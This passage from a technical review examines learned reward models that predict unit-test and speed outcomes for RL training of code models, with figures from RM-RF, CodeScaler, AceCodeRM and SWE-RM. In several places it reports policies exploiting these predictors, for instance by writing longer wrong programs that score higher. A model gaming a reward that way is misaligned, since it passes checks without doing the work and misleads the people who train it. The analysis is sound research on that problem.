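In Go, RM-RF instead underestimates how many of the strongest models' tests are useful. It approved 41% of GPT-5's tests when 67% were useful, so it missed at least 39% of the useful ones. Across models, the real share of useful tests ranges from 17% to 67%, but the predicted share ranges only from 25% to 41%.

These errors partly cancel in the overall figures. For GPT-OSS-120B, the prediction is 16 points too low in Go, 16 points too high in Java and four points too high in Python, yet the overall shares are 30% and 29%. Bruches and colleagues take small differences as a sign that RM-RF can replace full test runs "without losing accuracy", but a reward based on it would be wrong in each language.

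*TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the same team, helps explain the Java results. The same six models created, repaired and updated test files in its 1,539 tasks. It also served as a validation set for reward models, including RM-RF. The table compares the models' pass rates in Java with the shares from the RM-RF paper.

| Test-writing model | Pass rate in *TAM-Eval* | Predicted useful | Really useful |
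|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.3% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.3% | 13% | 2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6.1% | 14% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 4.6% | 6% | 1% |
| Devstral-small | 3.4% | 5% | 1% |

For all six models, RM-RF's prediction is closer to the pass rate than to the share of useful tests. It seems to have predicted fairly well how often Java tests would run, but greatly overestimated how often they would be useful.

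This comparison assumes that both papers evaluated the same generated tests, which is likely but not certain. In Go, the real shares for five of the six models are within one point of their *TAM-Eval* pass rates, but Qwen3-Coder has 52% in one paper and 34.4% in the other. If the tests are the same, they also differ from RM-RF's training data because the models in *TAM-Eval* rewrote entire test files and had up to three attempts, with error messages in between, whereas each training sample added a single test.

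### Gemini in Go

In Go, Gemini-2.5-Flash came last by execution, at 17%, but tied for first by prediction, at 41%. *TAM-Eval* offers a possible reason. Gemini wrote the longest Go test files, averaging 13,463 characters, about three times as long as Qwen3-Coder's. They also had the most assertions (individual checks), about 30 per file. Common errors in the generated Go tests included undefined names and unused imports. RM-RF may give a high score to a long file with many assertions, even though a single unused import prevents the whole file from compiling.

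No experiment has tested this explanation. If it is right, a policy could raise its predicted reward by writing longer tests, whether or not they compile. A compiler check would catch these errors without running any tests, but the project would still have to build.

### The cases the filters removed

Bruches and colleagues tested RM-RF only on projects that are easy to run. They left out projects that needed additional dependencies, installation instructions or extra downloads, and tests that took longer than 30 seconds. *TAM-Eval* adds that neither the source file nor the test file could import a non-standard package. The researchers also ran each test twice to check that it was stable, and removed the longest 1% of files and those with fewer than 20 lines.

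These filters make sense for a dataset whose labels come from running code, but they remove the projects on which prediction would save the most time. Missing dependencies are one of the two errors that RM-RF detects least reliably, and they are probably more common in projects with many dependencies. Its accuracy on those projects could well be lower than the published figures. It may also be less accurate on slow code, since the models that Lyu and colleagues tested hardly ever predicted the output of programs that ran for more than a second.

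### Coverage and kill rate as goals

Even a perfect RM-RF would predict only coverage and kill rate, and a policy trained on those might not write tests that find real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had a version with a known bug and a fixed version.

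When the models saw the fixed code, certain coverage measures and the mutation score helped compare how well the models' tests caught real bugs. This setting matches regression testing, where the code already works and the tests should catch mistakes in later changes. When the models saw the buggy code and had to expose the bug, coverage was not a reliable guide.

Mutation testing doesn't apply in that second case, because it requires a suite that passes on the original code. RM-RF's labels have the same limitation. If the source file contains a bug, a test that correctly detects the bug fails, and the pipeline would probably label that test incorrect. A policy trained on those labels would learn to write tests that agree with the existing code. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes more generally that rewarding one property of a test, such as coverage, doesn't by itself show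 that another has improved.

### Training on predicted test quality

Bruches and colleagues did not test RM-RF in a reinforcement learning experiment, which they list as one of its limitations. No training run published up to December 2026 appears to have used RM-RF as the reward.

A learned reward for unit tests had already worked in training, but it predicted something easier. In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2023), researchers trained a reward model to copy the scores of a static analyser, a tool like Pylint. The analyser could have supplied the scores itself, but the researchers preferred a learned model because it can combine several measures and score code that the analyser fails to process.

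Later projects with goals closer to RM-RF's have kept execution. *MIST-RL* (2026) gives each new test credit only for mutants that earlier tests in the suite didn't kill:

reward for a test = sum of the weights of the mutants that it is the first to kill

This is almost the quantity that RM-RF tries to predict, but it is measured in real runs and distinguishes a test that kills ten new mutants from one that kills a single mutant. *Ockhamareto* (2026) also runs tests against mutants to compute its reward. On its main benchmark, the trained policy killed 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.60 tests. The untrained model killed 14.5% with about as many tests, and ordinary GRPO with a reward for the whole suite killed 18.9% with 3.43 tests. Results like these would be the baseline for a policy trained on RM-RF's predictions.

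*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCALF, the nearest published use of a learned predictor. Its policy receives a faulty program and must find an input that exposes the fault and the correct output for that input. A reward model scores the steps of the policy's reasoning. To label a step for training, the researchers had a language model complete the attempt eight times from that point and ran the resulting tests. A step counted as good if the success rate after it was at least 90% of the rate before it. They then kept only attempts for which a second language model agreed with every step's label.

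During reinforcement learning, an attempt earns 1 point if running code shows that the input exposes the fault, and another if it shows that the expected output is right. Only if the attempt earns both points is the reward model's score added, to set how much credit each step receives. Gan and colleagues introduced this condition because a policy might otherwise learn to exploit the reward model on unfamiliar attempts. Their 7B policy produced a valid bug-exposing test in 28.83% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 25.86% for the best earlier method. Part of that gain may come from a separate technique for learning from failed attempts.

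## Can predictors rank programs by speed and memory use?

Predictors can rank programs by speed or memory use, but much less reliably when the programs all solve the same problem. The best-documented predictor has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with measured memory use when it ranks solutions to many problems together. Within a single problem, a correlation of about 0.5 is common. Results for run time are weaker. Ranking programs by speed or memory use also doesn't show whether they are correct.

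### Inputs, machines and noise

A correct program normally passes its tests on every run and every machine, but its speed depends on the input, the machine and whatever else the machine is running.

Rollouts 1 and 3 in the worked example are both correct, but rollout 1 computes the square root directly, while rollout 3 counts up to it. The largest test input is 36, so both finish almost instantly and their run times would be hard to tell apart. For an input of a trillion, rollout 3 would loop a million times, while rollout 1 would still need only a few operations. A predictor that is given the code but not the inputs can't determine whether they are large enough for this difference to matter.

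Repeated timings of the same program also differ. *Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2025) discarded three warm-up runs of each Python program and then timed 11 more. *Measuring Code Efficiency Optimization Capabilities with ACEOB* (Pan, Shao and Lyu, 2024) timed each program 30 times and kept the median. Memory use varies less, and Akhauri and colleagues measured it only once per program. They recorded the peak amount that Python itself allocated, which can miss memory used by compiled libraries.

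### A model that writes numbers

The Regression Language Model (RLM) that Akhauri and colleagues built at Cornell and Google has about 300 million parameters. A pretrained encoder reads the code, and a small decoder writes the predicted value as a sign, an exponent and three digits. For 72.5, it writes a plus sign, the exponent −1 and the digits 7, 2 and 5:

+725 × 10⁻¹ = 72.5

Writing predictions as digits lets one model predict values from about 0.01 to 1,000,000 without rescaling them. In a test on neural-network designs, this method gave a Spearman correlation of 0.80. A version with a single numerical output reached 0.72 with rescaling and 0.48 without it. For each program, the RLM generates 64 numbers and uses their median as its prediction.

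Small general-purpose language models did far worse than the RLM at predicting memory use. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B reached a correlation of 0.17 and Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.15, compared with about 0.90 for the RLM. The two general-purpose models often produced units or other text instead of a usable number. The comparison somewhat favours the RLM, because its input could include 2,048 tokens of code, while theirs was limited to 1,024.

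The table shows the RLM's main results, each measured on up to 1,024 test programs. APPS and CodeNet contain solutions to programming exercises, and Triton kernels are small programs that run on a GPU.

| Programs | Predicted quantity | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| APPS, Python | Peak memory | 0.93 |
| CodeNet, C++ (highest of 24 languages) | Memory | 0.75 |
| CodeNet, Python | Memory | 0.65 |
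| CodeNet, PHP (lowest of 24 languages) | Memory | 0.35 |
| Triton kernels | Run time on an Nvidia A6000 | 0.52 |

The average over the 24 CodeNet languages is 0.57. Only the Triton result is about speed, so the 0.93 is not evidence that the RLM can find fast programs.

### Ranking solutions to one problem

All the correlations in the table are pooled over many problems, while GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. Akhauri and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, ranking the solutions separately for each APPS problem with more than eight solutions in the test set. The correlation was above 0.54 for more than half of these problems.

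If predictions and measurements roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.54 means that the RLM orders 69% of pairs correctly. The pooled correlation of 0.93 would mean 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The RLM also picked the solution with the lowest memory use significantly more often than the one time in nine expected from choosing randomly among nine solutions.

Some of the low correlations occur because the solutions barely differ in memory use. The typical standard deviation of memory use was 0.56% of the mean in the five problems where the RLM's rankings were least accurate, and 3.7% in the five where they were most accurate.

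The RLM is not precise enough for such small differences. In one published example, it predicted 5,488 bytes for a solution that used 5,464, and 10,489.5 for another that used 9,672. It got the order right because the second needed almost twice as much memory. But its error on the second, about 818 bytes, is larger than either of the two spreads.

A 56-byte difference in memory use would hardly matter to a user, but GRPO would turn it into advantages as large as those from a much larger difference. A memory reward should therefore treat nearly equal predictions as ties.

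### Familiar problems and missing inputs

The CodeNet data contain neither the problem statements nor the programs' inputs, so the RLM would have no basis for an accurate prediction on an unfamiliar problem. Akhauri and colleagues explain that it can predict memory use on CodeNet because the training and test sets contain solutions to the same problems. The RLM can identify a problem from the code and base its prediction on how much memory similar solutions used. The range from 0.75 to 0.35 therefore applies to new solutions to known problems, and the figures would probably be lower for a policy training on new problems.

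Familiarity with the problems probably helps on APPS too. When Akhauri and colleagues left out the problem statement, which the RLM normally receives, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. They present this as another case where shared problems help prediction. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025), a follow-up that trains the RLM further with reinforcement learning, splits the APPS programs at random, which can put solutions to the same problem in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole problems would better test whether the RLM can be used as a reward.

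Updating the predictor for new code can also make its predictions worse. For each of nine languages, Akhauri and colleagues fine-tuned the RLM on 1,024 additional programs in that language before testing it. The correlation fell in all nine, from 0.73 to 0.60 for C++ and from 0.64 to 0.45 for Python.

### From human code to generated code

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5, a code model with 220 million parameters, to predict the run time of Python contest solutions. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual run times was 0.71 for programs written by people but only 0.22 for ChatGPT's programs, even though they counted only those that passed their tests. A policy's rollouts are also generated code, so the lower correlation is more relevant to ranking them.

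They trained a second predictor on relative speed, with a score of 100 for the fastest known solution to a problem, 50 for the median and 0 for the slowest. Its correlation was lower than the first predictor's on human code (0.60) but higher on ChatGPT's code (0.39). This score removes differences between problems with long and short run times, which makes it closer to what GRPO needs.

Pan and colleagues then used predicted speed to choose among ten generated programs. This raised the average speed score of PolyCoder, an older code model, from 48 for a random choice to 72. ChatGPT scored 55, but about 60% of its programs passed their tests, while none of PolyCoder's did. Pan and colleagues accept broken code at this stage because they expect programmers to repair it. In reinforcement learning, a policy rewarded for predicted speed would learn to write more broken code.

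### Performance-aligned training

An early project combined measured and predicted speed in one reward. Nichols, Polasam and colleagues (2024), in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code*, trained a policy on contest problems with tests and on synthetic problems without them. The reward had three cases:

- If a contest program fails its tests, the reward is −1.
- If it passes, the reward is (median run time of known solutions / its own run time) − 1.
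- For a synthetic problem, the reward is the score from a reward model.

A contest program that is twice as fast as the median gets a reward of 1, and one that takes twice as long gets −0.5. A correct program's reward stays above −1, however slow it is.

The reward model learned from pairs of fast and slow programs. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin that depends on the measured times:

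loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(score of fast − score of slow − margin))))

margin = the smaller of 3 and (slow run time / fast run time)

If the slow program takes twice as long as the fast one, the margin is 2. A score difference of 2 then gives a loss of 0.69, instead of 0.13 without the margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin was zero for synthetic pairs, which had no measured times.

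The reward model gave the faster program the higher score in 93% of held-out pairs, but these pairs were easy. For contest problems, the fast program was one of the five fastest solutions and the slow one came from the slowest half. One policy's attempts at the same problem will often be much closer in speed. About 5% of the slow programs were replaced with incorrect ones to discourage the model from rewarding broken code.

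On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, the policy's average speed-up over the reference programs rose from 0.9 to 1.6 for serial code and from 1.9 to 4.5 for code running on eight cores. Its programs were also correct more often. It is unclear how much the learned reward contributed to these gains, because training used real timings for the contest problems. Nichols and colleagues also trained a version without synthetic data, and it wrote slower parallel code. But they removed the synthetic data from every stage of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model either.

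### Measured run time as the reward

More recent work still measures programs directly and tries to make the measurements reliable. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first checks each program for correctness, then times it on large inputs and compares it with human solutions. Ordinary contest tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so small disturbances could change how the programs ranked.

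Suppose five human solutions take 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds on a test. A program that takes 0.9 seconds is slower than two of the five, which puts it at the 40th percentile. If a busy machine slows it by 20%, it takes 1.08 seconds and moves to the 60th. A program rewarded for being in the faster half would lose its reward, although its code is the same.

Real timings varied even more when programs ran on the machines used for training. Rerunning unchanged code moved its percentile rank by an average of 41.2 points. Chambon and colleagues therefore moved the timing to separate processors and corrected for drift in their speed. The correction raised the Spearman correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96. Once percentiles were averaged over many tests, a program's score changed by only about 3 points between measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points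 apart on average.

The table compares rewards for a 7B policy. The last two columns count only programs that are both correct and faster than most human solutions. For single training runs, differences of less than about two points could be chance.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest 50% | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
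| Passing the original and added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Average run time, for correct programs only | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Correct and in fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chambon and colleagues found that the best reward for speed was a single yes-or-no condition. They also tried separate rewards for correctness and speed, counting speed only for correct programs. With a yes-or-no speed reward, 29.8% of programs were in the fastest half, compared with 24.3% with a reward that increased continuously with speed. They think this is because coarse rewards filter out timing noise. *Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation* also reports its best result with a yes-or-no percentile reward, which raised a speed-conditioned success rate from 18.1% to 27.7%.

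Correctness still fell on other problems, even though it was checked first. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B policy trained for the fastest 30% solved 40.6% of problems, while the policy trained on the original tests solved 44.2%.

### When a predicted speed ranking is usable

A program that crashes immediately is fast, so even a perfect speed predictor needs a separate check for correctness. Adding a speed score to a correctness score doesn't solve this, because a wrong program can still get points for being fast.

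Suppose instead that the tests decide which programs are correct and the predictor ranks only those. Incorrect programs get a reward of −1, the faster correct program gets 1 and the slower one gets 0.5. In a group with two correct and two incorrect programs, the advantages are +1.26, +0.70, −0.98 and −0.98. If the predictor ranks the two correct programs in the wrong order, they swap advantages, but training still favours both over the incorrect ones.

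When all four programs are correct, only the predictor's ranking determines which become more likely. Rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so a wrong ranking makes the faster programs less likely. Chambon and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, partly because a single timing error could otherwise have too much influence. Skipping that step in this example would reduce the advantages to ±0.25, so a wrong ranking would still make the faster programs less likely, but by a smaller amount.

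A general language model used as the judge would often make such mistakes. When Chambon and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B which of two correct solutions was faster, it was right 68% of the time. It was right 59% of the time for pairs of human and policy solutions, whose timings were closer. A predictor is more likely to be useful when attempts use different algorithms, such as the loop in rollout 3 and the direct calculation in rollout 1, than when they differ only in small details.

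A predictor can save only a limited amount of time because the correctness tests still have to run. In Chambon and colleagues' experiments, adding the large tests made training take about 25% longer, so replacing them with a predictor that took no time could shorten training by at most 20%. The possible saving is even smaller for memory, because one extra run gives a fairly stable measurement.

A learned ranking makes more sense when each measurement takes minutes or requires a machine that the training system can't use. The predictor should then be trained on measurements from that machine, with inputs of the size that matters. Before using its ranking as a reward, a team should time a sample of the policy's own correct programs and compare the predicted and measured rankings within each problem. If the predicted ranking is reliable only for large differences, the reward should have a few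 levels and count close scores as ties.

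## Does training on predicted rewards produce code that passes real tests?

In the best published cases, training on predicted rewards does produce code that passes real tests. Policies trained on CodeScaler's predictions passed real tests more often than policies trained on pass/fail results, and adding predicted scores to real results improved a policy that repairs software. Both successes still relied on execution, because the predictors learned from tens of thousands of attempts that researchers had already run. Other predictors produced worse policies than execution did. One made training collapse, even though it chose among finished attempts almost as well as a predictor that worked.

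### AceCodeRM

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison between predicted and real rewards in *ACECODER*. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests for each programming question and kept only those passed by a stronger code model's solution. They ran 16 programs per question and formed about 300,000 pairs. The better program in each pair passed more than 80% of its tests and had a pass rate more than 40 percentage points above the other's. They trained a predictor, AceCodeRM, on these pairs.

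The table shows average benchmark scores for three policies, each trained once on AceCodeRM's scores and once on test results. The training method was Reinforce++, which is related to GRPO.

| Starting policy | Before training | Predicted reward | Real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

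Training on the predicted reward scored higher in one comparison, by 0.6 points. With the base model it scored 3.2 points lower, and the policy's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, fell from 28.7 to 25.7. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to exploit the predictor.

The choice of training pairs for AceCodeRM may have made this easier. The pairs left out programs that failed every test, because the cause could be a small syntax error or a missing package. AceCodeRM therefore had few examples from which to learn to score code that can't run low. A base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, probably writes more of that code than the other two policies.

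AceCodeRM was more useful for selecting programs than for training the model that writes them. Using it to choose the best of 64 programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct raised the model's average score by 2.6 points, while training the model on AceCodeRM's scores raised the average by 0.1.

### CodeScaler's training pairs

Zhu and colleagues took Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, and trained it further on pairs of programs. The better program in each pair passed every test, and the worse one failed at least one. The pairs came from an ordinary execution-based run in which they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the 24,000 contest problems in the DeepCoder set.

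They also added pairs in which the worse program was written for a different problem. Without these pairs, a policy might earn high scores with tidy code unrelated to the problem. The table shows how the extra pairs affected results on a held-out set that included mismatched programs.

| Share of mismatched examples | Average score of mismatched code | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6.87 | 0.911 |
| 30% | −14.85 | 0.990 |
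| 50% | −17.45 | 0.990 |

Zhu and colleagues used 30%. This test includes mismatched programs, so the AUC of 0.990 doesn't show how well CodeScaler separates correct from incorrect attempts at the right problem.

### A reward of zero for invalid code

A sandbox rejects broken code automatically, but a predictor may give it a high score. The CodeScaler training system therefore checks each answer before scoring it. The answer must contain a single code block, and Python's parser must accept the code. If either check fails, the reward is exactly zero. Otherwise the reward is:

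reward = ln(1 + e^score)

The transformed score is always above zero, so valid code always gets a higher reward than invalid code. A score of −2 becomes 0.13, a score of 3 becomes 3.05, and a score of 8 stays almost exactly 8.

The transformation is necessary because a predictor trained on pairs can give a valid program a negative score. At the start of training, 32.2% of rollouts had negative scores. If three valid programs score 3, −1 and −2, and a fourth doesn't parse and gets zero, the fourth ranks above two of the valid programs.

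| Program | Score | Advantage without transformation | Reward | Advantage with transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3 | +1.60 | 3.05 | +1.73 |
| Valid | −1 | −0.53 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| Valid | −2 | −1.07 | 0.13 | −0.59 |
| Doesn't parse | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.69 |

Without the transformation, the broken program ranks second and GRPO neither raises nor lowers its probability, whereas with the transformation GRPO lowers its probability more than any other program's. The transformation matters less as training proceeds, because it hardly changes high scores and the average score of the 8B policy's rollouts rose from 1.73 to 8.82 in 200 steps.

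The share of invalid answers rose to 30–37%, then fell to about 7% for the 8B policy and 1.3% for the 14B policy by step 250. The parser checks only syntax, so it accepts a program that uses an undefined variable. A static checker such as the one Ouyang and colleagues used as a reward would catch that error.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the checks and the transformation to the original Skywork model, which raised the trained policy's average on the four benchmarks described below from 29.33 to 32.00. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler raised the average further, to 38.56, so the new training pairs contributed more than the checks and the transformation did.

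### CodeScaler against execution

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 250 steps on the DeepCoder problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Only the reward changed between runs. The table gives the share of programs that passed real tests, averaged over three benchmarks of contest problems (LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and Codeforces) and MBPP, which contains short Python exercises.

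| Reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Execution, pass or fail | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Execution, share of tests passed | 36.88 | 42.83 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Training on CodeScaler's scores beat training on pass/fail results from execution by 1.55 points for the 8B policy and 4.23 points for the 14B policy. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to CodeScaler's graded scores, which can distinguish a nearly correct program from one that is far from correct when both fail.

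Execution can also give graded rewards. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the 14B policy scored 42.83, so a simple change to the execution reward achieved most of CodeScaler's gain. The pass/fail run also did unusually badly on MBPP, scoring 75.45, while even AceCodeRM's policy scored 81.22.

Another version of the paper includes a fifth benchmark, LiveBench, where pass/fail execution beat CodeScaler for the 14B policy, 42.90 to 36.66. Including LiveBench halves CodeScaler's average lead over pass/fail execution for the 14B policy, to 2.13 points, and puts CodeScaler level with rewarding the share of tests passed (42.00 against 41.97). For the 8B policy, CodeScaler's average lead over pass/fail execution grows slightly, to 1.82 points.

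Zhu and colleagues then trained policies on two sets of synthetic problems, KodCode and rStar-Coder, with tests generated by language models. These tests can be weak. One rStar-Coder problem allows inputs up to 30, but its tests stop at 9, so a solution that is far too slow for larger inputs passes them all. The table again shows averages over the first four benchmarks.

| Training problems | Policy | Pass or fail | Share of tests passed | CodeScaler |
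|---|---|---|---|---|
| KodCode | 8B | 33.54 | 33.66 | 35.26 |
| KodCode | 14B | 37.73 | 37.16 | 39.44 |
| rStar-Coder | 8B | 35.43 | 36.27 | 36.07 |
| rStar-Coder | 14B | 38.42 | 41.18 | 40.60 |

As a training reward, CodeScaler beat pass/fail execution in all four comparisons. Zhu and colleagues write that it also "consistently outperforms" rewarding the share of tests passed, but their results for rStar-Coder contradict this. Over all six combinations of policy and problem set, training with CodeScaler scored an average of 2.0 points higher than training with pass/fail execution and 0.9 points higher than training with the share of tests passed.

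The evidence for CodeScaler's strict labels is also mixed. An 8B policy averaged 38.56 when trained with the standard version of CodeScaler and 37.94 when trained with a version that treated programs as correct if they passed more than 70% of their tests. But the looser labels gave better results on CodeContests and Codeforces. Their lower average came mostly from MBPP, where the policy scored 71.09 instead of 75.90.

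### Execution paid for in advance

CodeScaler was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions that Qwen3-8B-Base generated for the DeepCoder problems. In the main 8B experiment, it then provided rewards for the same base model on the same problems. Many of these problems were already in its training data, so it didn't have to judge unfamiliar tasks.

KodCode and rStar-Coder provide new problems, but their weaker tests put training on execution rewards at a disadvantage. None of these comparisons uses new problems with thorough tests, which would be the most informative experiment.

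The 250-step run that generated CodeScaler's labels also produced a policy trained on execution. Training another copy of the same model with CodeScaler improved the result by 1.55 points, but took a second run of the same length. A fairer comparison would train the first policy on execution for another 250 steps. Training a predictor makes more sense if many later policies use it, or if the new problems have no tests.

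Zhu and colleagues took the 8B policy they had trained with CodeScaler and trained it for another 250 steps on 20,000 generated problems without tests. Its score rose from 19.61 to 22.18 on Codeforces, from 75.90 to 77.54 on MBPP and from 24.80 to 25.76 on LiveCodeBench, but by only 0.10 points on CodeContests. Some of this gain may come from the longer training rather than the new problems, because in a separate run of 650 steps on only the DeepCoder problems, the policy's real success rate kept rising along with the predicted reward.

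Better labels helped even when the predictor was the same size. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of CodeScaler on rollouts labeled using KodCode's weaker tests, then used each version to train an 8B policy on rStar-Coder. The policy averaged 36.07 with the original, 35.40 with the second version and 35.43 with pass/fail execution, so the predictor trained on weaker labels had no advantage over execution.

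CodeScaler also tends to give long answers higher scores. Zhu and colleagues found 347 groups in which the highest-scored program was wrong. On average, these programs were 28% longer than the highest-scored programs that were correct. One task was to count the swaps needed to move all the black balls in a row to the right. A correct 278-character program scored 3.97, while a 661-character program that moved the black balls to the left scored 7.53. If GRPO compared only these two, it would make the wrong program more likely.

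### Selection results don't predict training results

*SWE-RM* compares two early predictors that read the full record of an attempt and its patch. They were almost equally good at selection (+4.7 points for A and +4.5 for B), but only A worked as a reward, and training with B collapsed. B's AUC was 0.095 lower than A's, and its scores were about three times further from the observed success rates. Best-of-N selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, so it doesn't reveal such errors among the other attempts. For example, if a predictor gives one correct attempt 0.95, four other correct attempts 0.2 each and three wrong attempts 0.6 each, selection returns a correct attempt. But the mean score is 0.44, so GRPO discourages the four correct attempts that scored 0.2 and encourages all three wrong ones.

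The CodeScaler experiments show the same mismatch between how well a predictor selects programs and how well it works for training. For each of five predictors, the table gives the average result when it chose among eight programs and the average result of the 8B policy trained on its scores. These averages include LiveBench.

| Predictor | Selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 41.17 | 28.73 |
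| AceCodeRM 7B | 40.48 | 32.25 |
| CodeScaler 1.7B | 38.16 | 33.36 |
| CodeScaler 4B | 39.82 | 36.03 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 44.15 | 36.82 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.1. The 4B version of CodeScaler was worse than Skywork at selection, but the policy trained with CodeScaler scored 7.3 points higher. Part of that gap is because Skywork did not have the syntax check in this comparison. The programs for selection also came from a different policy. Still, a team choosing between the two models by selection results alone would have picked Skywork.

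### Does calibration matter?

A predictor is well calibrated if about 70% of the attempts it scores 0.7 succeed, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the SWE-RM team sorted the scores into ten ranges and compared the average score in each with the actual success rate:

ECE = sum over ranges of (share of attempts in the range × |average score − success rate|)

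For example, suppose a predictor scores half of the attempts 0.9 and the other half 0.2. If 60% of the first half and 20% of the second succeed, the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

*SWE-RM* argues that calibration matters because the score sets the size of the update. But a perfectly calibrated predictor does not always give the same update on average as the true results, although the paper's appendix says it does. Suppose 40% of attempts succeed and a predictor scores every attempt 0.4. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but it rewards good and bad attempts equally, so the policy learns nothing.

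The appendix also analyses a simpler training method that weights each attempt by its raw score. The experiments instead subtracted the group mean from each score and divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. With this normalization, scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 produce the same advantages as 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. If the first set is perfectly calibrated, the second has a calibration error of 0.2, yet the policy receives identical updates.

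Calibration errors can still do harm if they differ between attempts at the same problem, such as overconfidence only about long patches. But poor calibration may not be why training with B collapsed. B also ranked attempts less well than A, and the two predictors learned from different data. A's training set had two successful attempts for every failed one and came from several policies and collections of tasks. B's had four failures for every success, and all its examples came from one collection and from models other than the policy.

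### What SWE-RM learned from

The final predictor, also called SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters and uses three billion at a time. Its labels, like CodeScaler's, came from running the code. The team collected more than 400,000 attempts by Qwen3-Coder and Claude models, ran the projects' tests on them, and kept about 100,000. They removed problems that no attempt had solved, since the tests for those might be unfair.

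When the predictor was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because it occasionally gave a wrong attempt a very high score and more candidates made such a mistake more likely. Selection improved as the training set grew to about 25,000 examples, and only slightly after that. Calibration also improved with more data. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481 with 500 training examples, seven times the error with 100,000.

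The mix of successes and failures had a large effect on calibration but a small one on ranking. These results are for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash:

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | ECE | Success rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1 to 8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

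The large calibration errors in the lower rows are mostly expected, because Qwen3-Coder-Flash solves about half of the problems and a predictor trained mainly on failures will underestimate its chances. Correcting the scores for the different success rate would remove much of this error without changing their order, so the mix matters less for GRPO than the ECE column suggests.

Training on attempts by several models also helped. The AUC was 0.804 with a mixture, compared with 0.785 with attempts by the evaluated model alone and 0.778 with attempts by Claude alone. This agrees with the earlier finding in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that a mixture works better than either source alone.

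Several earlier predictors had an input limit of 32,000 tokens. Only 12.5% of attempts fit within that limit, and the rest received no score. At 128,000 tokens, 99.5% fit, and the success rate after selection rose from 67.4% to 73.0%. At 256,000 tokens, the success rate was 74.4%.

### SWE-RM's hybrid reward

For reinforcement learning, the team combined the predictor's score s, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test result:

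- If the patch passes the tests, the reward is 1 + s.
- If the attempt ends without a working patch, the reward is s.
- If the attempt is unfinished, the reward is s − 0.5.

A resolved attempt therefore gets a reward between 1 and 2, and a finished but unresolved one gets between 0 and 1. Even a badly wrong predictor can't rank an unresolved attempt above a resolved one. At worst they tie, when the predictor scores the resolved attempt exactly 0 and the unresolved one exactly 1.

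The predictor ranks attempts only against others with the same test result, except that it can also place an unfinished attempt above a finished failure. Unfinished attempts receive rewards between −0.5 and 0.5. One with a score of 0.9 receives 0.4, more than a finished failure with a score of 0.2 receives.

A correct ranking doesn't guarantee that GRPO encourages every resolved attempt. Suppose a group has three resolved attempts scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and one failure scored 0.8.

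| Test result | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 0.9 | 1.9 | +0.98 |
| Resolved | 0.9 | 1.9 | +0.98 |
| Resolved | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.67 |
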